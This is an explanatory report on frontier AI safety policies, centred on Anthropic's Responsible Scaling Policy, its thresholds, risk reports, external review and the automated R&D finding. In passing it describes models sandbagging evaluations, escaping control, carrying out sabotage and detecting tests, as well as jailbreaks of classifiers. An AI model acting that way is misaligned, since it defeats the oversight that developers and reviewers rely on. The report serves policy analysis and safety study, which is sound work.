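# Frontier AI scaling policies and incident response plans: what they contain and how they have been applied

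## What scaling policies and incident response plans are

A frontier safety policy is a published document in which an AI developer describes how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Its core is a promise that if a model turns out to have a specified dangerous capability, the developer will have specified protections in place before going further. For example, if a model can walk a beginner through producing a biological weapon, the protections might be filters that block such requests and defences against theft of the model. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, a name people once used for all such policies. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

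An incident response plan is the developer's internal procedure for detecting a failure, ranking its seriousness, containing it, investigating it and reporting it. If the filters in the example let a dangerous request through, or an intruder copies the model, the staff on duty need to know who can shut off access in the middle of the night, which logs to preserve and whom to tell outside the company. A safety policy is of little help with these questions. However, a breach can show that a safeguard the developer relied on does not hold, and the developer then needs to reconsider its decision under that policy to release the model.

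### From a proposal to a legal duty

The idea for these policies came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was still called ARC Evals in 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defined such a policy as a statement of what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. METR posted the proposal on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic (2023) published the first actual policy and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. Anthropic sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological material, and accepted that the scheme implicitly required it to pause training if its models advanced faster than its safety measures.

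METR wanted a policy that could be accepted both by people who favour a moratorium and by people who think the worry about danger is premature. Both can accept a policy that halts development only when tests find dangerous abilities. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation. A cautious developer that slows down may let an incautious one take the lead, so METR included an exception. A developer that had exhausted other ways of stopping its rivals might in some scenarios keep scaling, provided that it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Later arguments about "marginal risk", the risk that one developer's model adds to the risk from other available models, arise from the same problem.

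The idea spread to most of the industry at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen companies that promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They included Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Under the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and to proceed only if the residual risk (what remains once safeguards are in place) stayed below them. If no safeguard could achieve that, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Companies could define their thresholds by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use.

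Legislators turned the voluntary commitments into legal duties in 2025 and 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules back to the company frameworks. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, so a Californian developer that ignores its own policy now risks breaking the law. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" in California and "serious incidents" in the EU. In February 2026, however, Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed the language that had implied a pause, on the ground that a developer that holds back alone falls behind.

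### From threat to decision

A scaling policy starts from a threat model, a plausible path from an AI system to catastrophic harm. The developer uses it to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that path becomes feasible and stronger protection becomes necessary. Google DeepMind, for instance, looks for the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause the harm. Evaluations then test how close a model comes to the threshold. If the model reaches it, the developer needs the matching safeguards, which can be any measures that lower the risk, such as monitoring users, limiting access or protecting the model's files. Finally, someone has to decide whether to release the model, restrict it or stop work on it.

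METR illustrated the chain with biological weapons. The need for expertise is one of the barriers that keep would-be attackers from building them, and a sufficiently able model could supply it. METR's conditions for such a model are that users cannot get its help with a weapon and that nobody can steal it. If a developer cannot meet the first condition, METR said it should not deploy the model, even inside the company, where use often begins before any public release. If it cannot prevent theft, it should secure the model as well as it can and build no more models with such abilities until its security improves.

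METR's other example concerned a model that could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. Security for such a model has to keep outsiders from stealing it and may also have to keep it from escaping. For more extreme abilities, such as automating AI research, METR thought that adequate protection might depend on basic science that does not yet exist, and that a policy might then commit the developer to an indefinite pause. METR also asked for accountability, meaning that outsiders can check whether the developer keeps its promises and notice if it rewrites them in a hurry.

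### Why the threshold is set on capability

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest quantity to measure. It grows with the model's size and the amount of data. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk in general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Developers can forecast training compute early in a project, but it is a poor guide to danger, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends it only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. It also doesn't account for better prompting and tools, which can make the same model more capable after training ends.

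Capability thresholds are the most common approach in the company frameworks, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers don't measure risk directly, as the likelihood and severity of a harm, mostly because nobody can do it well. The same paper describes risk models that cover every scenario as extremely difficult to develop. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) also favours capability for a practical reason. People will disagree about where to draw a line, and it is much better to have that dispute while designing the test than once they have the result. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* proposes using risk to set the capability thresholds. Developers would fix a tolerable level of risk, model how harm would come about, and derive from the model the capabilities at which each safeguard becomes necessary.

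Meta is a partial exception because it asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces Meta's stated reason, which is to avoid reading too much risk into a capability alone. This requires a harder judgement, because Meta has to estimate what an attacker could have done without the model.

The policies deal with events that no developer can reverse, such as a man-made epidemic or the theft of a powerful model. Observed harm would be the strongest evidence of danger, but it comes too late. A threshold on capability lets the developer act before the harm occurs, though it will sometimes restrict a model that would never have hurt anyone.

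### Ability is easier to show than inability

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test has shown that it can do the task, but a failure is weaker evidence that it cannot, because the evaluators may have prompted it badly, given it the wrong tools or stopped too early. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats this as a fundamental limit of current methods. It argues that more thorough testing will not remove the limit, because there is no principled way to tell whether a test has drawn out everything a model can do. A model that fails a task may later succeed after further training or when someone finds a new way of interacting with it. The paper considers the problem less severe for misuse, where only abilities that human users can draw out matter, than for systems that might cause harm on their own.

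One partial remedy is for evaluators to train the model on worked examples of the task and test it again. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) regards this as some assurance against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. But better examples might have produced a higher score, so the result depends on the evaluator's skill. The paper therefore suggests setting thresholds low enough that a model scoring just below them is still some distance from being dangerous.

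Williams and Freund report that Anthropic has admitted to having an incentive not to declare a higher threshold reached when doing so would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. A finding that a model falls short of a threshold deserves more scrutiny than a finding that it has crossed one, because the evidence for it is weaker and the developer usually prefers that finding.

### The safety case

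A developer still has to argue from such evidence that a release is acceptable, and some have looked to older industries for a way to structure the argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe when used in a stated way. The method emerged in fields such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies had assured safety by following design rules. Accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s raised doubts about whether following rules made companies think through the safety of their systems. Under a safety case approach, a system counts as unsafe until its developer shows otherwise with a convincing argument.

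Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their sketch for a present-day model, the objective is that the model has a probability below 10⁻⁷ per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried (an "inability argument"), and the evidence consists of evaluation results and reports from outside testers. The scope allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and tools. Once improvements use up that allowance, the developer has to write a new case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also describes work throughout a system's life as a characteristic feature of safety cases in safety-critical industries.

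A safety policy applies to all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers a single model in a stated use. Buhl and colleagues add that a safety case must show that the developer followed its policy and explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable, which means defending the policy's thresholds.

A developer can no longer use an inability argument once its model acquires the relevant abilities. It then has to show that its safeguards work or that the model will not use those abilities to cause catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for much more dangerous systems. Critics in other industries have objected that safety cases give a false sense of assurance. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence on whether they are.

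### Security levels for model weights

Most safeguards on a model work only while the developer controls it. Anyone who copies the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run it without filters or monitoring. RAND (2024), the US research organisation, pointed out that a thief would need little more than computing power to run the model, which is cheap compared with training, and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights may reveal. RAND catalogued 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels by how strong an attacker a system can withstand. Developers and their critics now use these levels as a common scale.

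| Level | Attackers that the system can likely stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication; basic incident response capabilities |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights on servers only; protocols and funding for rapid incident response |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
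| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks; eight independent layers of security |

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably take help from the national security community. Its definition of SL5 requires only that one could "plausibly" claim such protection. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's best operation. The levels also do not specify how much security a given model needs, so a safety policy does this by tying a level to a capability threshold.

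*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, covers the know-how behind the models, which is worth stealing, as the weights are. This know-how is held in code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a brief conversation.

### What twelve policies have in common

By December 2025 twelve companies had published policies that METR counted as frontier safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared them on nine elements. All twelve include some safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds; Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA do not. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, eight set conditions for halting development, and nine address the timing of evaluations. Only seven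 state an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. Magic and xAI set thresholds without stating this intention, which weakens the thresholds because a poorly conducted test will tend to place a model below them.

These counts record whether a policy includes an element, not how strong that element is, and they go out of date. In its March 2025 edition, METR found conditions for halting deployment in eight policies and conditions for halting development in seven. The December count used Anthropic's policy as it stood before the 2026 rewrite.

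METR also listed the threats that each policy covers. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "AI R&D" for the automation of AI research and development.

| Developer | Threats covered, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN; autonomous AI R&D; cyber operations |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning R&D; misalignment |
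| Magic | Cyberoffence; AI R&D; autonomous replication and adaptation; biological weapons |
| Naver | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons |
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological |
| G42 | Biological; offensive cybersecurity |
| Cohere | Malicious use, such as malware; harmful outputs, such as illegal discrimination |
| Microsoft | CBRN; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy, including AI R&D |
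| Amazon | CBRN; offensive cyber operations; automated AI R&D |
| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |
| NVIDIA | Cyberoffence; CBRN; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale unlawful discrimination |

Every developer in the table except Cohere lists biological or chemical weapons, and every one except Naver lists some form of cyberattack. Only half list AI research. Some of the difference reflects the developers' businesses, as Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular domains of use rather than catastrophic risks alone.

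METR's nine elements do not include incident response. The closest element is the conditions for halting deployment, which apply when a model's safeguards are not ready in time. An incident occurs when a safeguard fails on a model that is already running, whether customers are using it or the company is using it internally.

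## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revised its policy eight times by July 2026. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, replaced most of the conditions Anthropic had imposed on itself with plans, public reports and recommendations for the whole industry. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the latest and took effect on 8 July.

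### AI Safety Levels and the original promise

Anthropic's original promise to pause applied to both development and deployment, according to Williams and Freund. Version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024, narrowed the term AI Safety Level (ASL), which had referred to both a class of models and the safeguards for that class, to mean only the safeguards. A separate list of capability thresholds determined which safeguards a model needed, so Anthropic could respond to one dangerous ability without moving the whole model to a higher class. Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI research. Instead of relying on tests fixed in advance, its staff now had to make a positive case that a model was still far enough from each threshold.

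ASL-3, the level above the one then in use, consisted of a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft. Anthropic (2026) describes the planned deployment safeguards as four layers. Access controls would adjust the safeguards to the user. Classifiers, which are models trained to recognise dangerous content, would screen prompts and answers in real time. A slower system would then recheck the answers, using a model that is inexpensive to run to flag anything suspicious and a stronger one to examine it. Finally, Anthropic would watch for new jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions) and patch them quickly. The security plans included requiring several people to authorise access to the weights and planting fake weights to catch intruders.

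Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. Earlier that month, in version 2.2 of the policy, it had removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that the ASL-3 security standard must stop. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give many people access to an unguarded model.

Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy found four lapses, all of which the company judged to pose minimal risk. It had finished a round of evaluations three days late and had replaced a test of autonomy without updating the policy that named the test. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin that the policy required between a tested model and a dangerous one. Anthropic responded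 to the late evaluations by lengthening the interval between evaluations from three months to six, and to the missing margin by accepting informal estimates instead. Each change had a reasonable technical case, but a developer that writes its own rules can always resolve a breach by relaxing the rule.

By early 2026 the hardest judgement was whether a model could automate AI research. Under version 2, once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research, Anthropic had to describe the risks of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of this threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, and two weeks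 later it replaced the whole policy.

### Four thresholds and two sets of safeguards

Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because of a collective action problem. It had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, but the danger to society depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It concedes that this has not yet happened, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

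Version 3 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. A three-column table sets both against four capability thresholds. In outline:

| Threshold | What the AI system can do | Anthropic's own plan | What every frontier developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Neither use of the model nor theft of its weights makes individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
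| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Substitute for the scarce experts that a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use; advise policymakers on specific threats | The same holds for well-resourced attackers, which probably takes security near RAND's SL4 |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe, given its access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | The systems will not carry out such sabotage |
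| Automated R&D | Fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as AI, energy or weapons | Security research, monitoring of all AI development, alignment assessments, better tests of safeguards, external review | State-backed attackers and insiders, up to the chief executive, gain no significant help towards a catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

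Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will continuously meet the industry standard for non-novel weapons and for misalignment. It states no such expectation for novel weapons. For those, it would extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses, but it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at SL4, which is meant to protect against state-sponsored attackers. SL4 appears only in the recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. So if a model passed either of the two most demanding thresholds, Anthropic could have weaker security than it recommends without breaching its policy.

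The novel weapons threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. A model meets the threshold if such a team could use it to design and deploy a weapon as damaging as COVID-19 or worse, when with only the best AI models of 2023 the team would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Without this fixed baseline, each new model might appear to add little to the one before, and the threshold might never be reached. Anthropic revised the threshold in version 3.3 (May 2026) to follow the threat more closely.

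None of the four thresholds concerns cyberattacks, although METR's December 2025 comparison still listed cyber operations among the threats in Anthropic's policy. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, calls the omission odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but thinks a developer has to deal with them in practice.

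The table also contains no fixed tests and few fixed controls. Anthropic still uses "ASL-3" for protections it already has, but it found lists of required controls too rigid for future models. It now asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained, which is similar to a safety case. This lets a developer respond to threats that nobody foresaw when the policy was written, but it makes compliance harder to check, because competent reviewers may disagree about whether an argument is strong, while a missing control is easy to see. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and thinks the best solution is for third parties to judge the arguments of all relevant developers, probably under government rules.

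### When research counts as automated

The automated R&D threshold has the most detailed definition of the four. For now, Anthropic applies it only to AI research. The threshold can be met either by models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or by "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

Progress counts as dramatic acceleration only if Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities advancing at twice the normal rate. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and it must seem likely that progress would accelerate even more if the trend continued.

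To illustrate the doubling, Anthropic supposes that in a normal year a developer's use of computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each triple. The two gains multiply, so the year's progress is worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Two such years are worth 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means a gain of about 81-fold in a single year. An 18-fold gain would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate, since log 18 divided by log 9 is about 1.3.

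Doubling the rate of progress would require algorithms to improve at more than twice their usual rate. If computing power still grew threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient within the year, an improvement that would normally take three years. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

That warning dates from version 3.1, in April 2026. Version 3.0 had described AI that could compress two years of progress from 2018 to 2024 into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress in capabilities or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic chose the first meaning.

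The second redefinition, in version 3.4, addressed cases where AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. For example, if easy ideas ran out, the yearly gain might fall from ninefold to threefold without AI tools but stay at ninefold with them. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would be without AI, since 3 × 3 = 9, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that such a case does not meet the threshold, because the slowdown might continue to cancel out the help from AI. Progress must now be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.

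This follows from Anthropic's aim of detecting the start of rapid recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems that speed up the work further. But it makes the threshold harder to reach than a comparison with an AI-free world alone would. Anthropic admits in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic sets out its plans for improving its safeguards in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It publicly grades itself against the roadmap's goals, which it states are not hard commitments. Anthropic will try not to weaken a goal simply because it failed to achieve it. All full-time employees can read the full version, while the public version has redactions.

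Anthropic (2026) listed these goals in May 2026:

| Goal | Target date |
|---|---|
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risks across the industry | 1 July 2026 |
| "Moonshot" research into unconventional forms of security | 15 and 30 September 2026 |
| Check training and behaviour systematically against Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's public statement of how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 |
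| Find more jailbreaks internally than outside participants in its bug bounty do | 1 January 2027 |
| Investigate some cyberattacks with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 |
| "Eyes on everything": central records of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for threats from staff, intruders or models | 1 January 2027 |
| Achieve most of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 |

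By then Anthropic had moved the date for the first phase of one moonshot project from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on ordinary security improvements first. After early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. RAND's SL5 depends on such isolation. Anthropic also finished an internal report on how long it should keep user data for safety purposes, then declined to set a further goal, saying that other internal processes would provide enough pressure.

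Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) says the company completed its jailbreak goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic built an automated system to attack its own safeguards and compared the results with those of bug bounties run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The goal covered only chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic judged success by its own report.

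### Risk Reports and external review

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly deployed model and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated R&D than earlier ones. Any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research inside the company falls into this second group. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses much greater risks of these kinds than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

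For each threat, Anthropic must state the residual risk in absolute terms, say whether that risk has crossed the threshold, and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic may also argue from marginal risk, but if it does so while industry-wide risk is high, it must publish its comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

The second report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), makes its case on misalignment in eight claims. One is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and is unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". Another is that Anthropic would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment existed. The case therefore depends heavily on the model not being misaligned. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may detect testing more often than it believes, which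 would weaken the evidence that they are not misaligned.

The policy requires external review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the automated R&D threshold, and the report is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if outsiders could not meaningfully assess its conclusions from the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can also request a review. According to Mowshowitz, it had not requested one for the August report.

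In a full review, reviewers receive the report with no redactions except those that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights. They have 30 days to comment publicly. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships there. They may not disclose confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

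The reviews so far have been voluntary and conducted on different terms. METR examined the February report's section on automated R&D, and in May METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public text in line with its updated review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed in October that Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions, but a review that the company can veto offers less assurance than one conducted under the policy's own rules would. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics have a wider concern, which is that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation and gets access only at the company's discretion.

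### Who makes the decision

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They inform the Board and the Trust afterwards. But if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the Board and the Trust must both approve the report. This requirement is the policy's strongest internal check, and it applies when Anthropic has the most reason to excuse a danger by pointing to its rivals.

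The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy, which the Board approves in consultation with the Trust. Version 3.2 gave the Trust more say over reviews by letting it request them and requiring its approval of the reviewers Anthropic chooses.

Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. At least 200 employees receive each Risk Report in full. Until version 3.4, all staff with regular clearance did. Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the information is very sensitive and the company is growing, but fewer people can now notice if a public version omits something important.

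About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside check of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its decisions were sound. The policy is voluntary, since Anthropic meets laws such as California's SB 53 through a separate compliance framework.

### The dispute over the pause

Appendix A contains what remains of Anthropic's promise to pause, and its commitments there depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may resume without that argument once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own measures match theirs, as far as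 it can tell. If only one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay development or deployment.

Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. This gap is deliberate, since Anthropic's collective-action argument describes that situation. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of the scenarios applies. Both commitments require clear or strong evidence about what other companies are doing, so when Anthropic is uncertain, it is usually not bound to delay.

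METR's 2023 proposal also made an exception for cases where competitors were reckless, but its default was to pause, whereas version 3 of Anthropic's policy calls for delay only in exceptional cases. Anthropic's rules on marginal risk keep something like the proposal's duty to disclose unsafe scaling.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz recounts an exchange between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Nathan Calvin, a critic of a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Calvin complained, among other things, that version 3 of the policy "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic cannot give adequate assurance about risk. Amodei replied by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made, including its support for SB 53, its strict filtering of biological content and its delay of the Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that these sacrifices were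 substantial but thinks that in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to make them. He considers the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate.

Amodei's examples are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety. They do not replace the commitment, which was meant to let outsiders know in advance what Anthropic would do when stopping became expensive. However, a promise to stop is worth little if the company would rewrite it rather than fall behind, and Anthropic can claim some credit for changing the text before it had to decide whether to stop.

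In April 2026, after readers had questioned the new language, version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause in circumstances that Appendix A does not cover. The current text goes slightly further, stating that Anthropic would "strongly consider" doing so, but neither wording requires it to pause. In November, Amodei (2026) described a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but said that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

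### What the thresholds have decided

Anthropic treats its most capable models as having passed the non-novel weapons threshold, so it keeps the ASL-3 protections on them. As of February 2026, its Roadmap listed passing the novel weapons threshold only as a possible advance in the following few months.

The August Risk Report covered February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also gave a worse rating for non-novel weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The classifiers are central to ASL-3, so for most of a year Anthropic had overestimated the protection its policy relied on. The rating for automated R&D stayed at "low", but with less confidence, because Anthropic's models were scoring near the maximum on its best tests.

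Anthropic said in August that AI had significantly sped up its research, but it did not yet believe the pace had doubled (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports METR's calculation that figures in the private version of Anthropic's report imply progress at 1.97 times the baseline. He adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. Because the figure is so close to 2, whether the threshold was crossed depends on the choice of baseline and on how much of the speed-up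 is attributed to AI.

The estimates rose over the following weeks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the system card, or safety document, released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7 times from a later card for a Haiku model.

METR then published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic on 5 November. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

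In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the measured rate of progress rose less than twofold. The staff estimates may be far too high, but they still illustrate why Anthropic distinguishes productivity from progress.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who described the investigation as her colleagues'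 work, concluded from the report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Five days later, in a prospectus for its stock market listing filed on 10 November, Anthropic agreed that the threshold was met, but on different grounds. It based the determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, states that Anthropic, with some uncertainty, does not consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. He found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

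A threshold that counts expected progress can give earlier warning, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is done. Anthropic had told investors on 2 November that it had previously identified such an acceleration only afterwards. But a forecast is harder to verify than a test result. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share, and the prospectus does not name the models or state the expected speed-up.

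The finding came before the safeguards were due. In the Roadmap, Anthropic had said that automated R&D was plausible as soon as early 2027 and that it expected to achieve most of its goals by then. Under the May schedule, "eyes on everything" was still two months away, and the broad security improvements were almost eight months away. It is also unclear which duties now apply. External review is compulsory when a model crosses the threshold, but Anthropic's finding was about its rate of progress, and its newest released model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

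On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, although he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. He also announced that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and would postpone it further if its security was not good enough by then. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, which had allowed the company to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic did this without waiting for its competitors to do the same, so a leading developer can evidently hold back a training run on its own for at least six weeks.

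## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025, requires the company to halt development of a sufficiently dangerous model until it has specified how to protect it. Anthropic gave up a commitment of this kind in February 2026. Version 2 replaced a first version from December 2023. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, but the twenty entries at the top of its *Safety Systems* page that autumn do not include one, so version 2 appears to be still in force.

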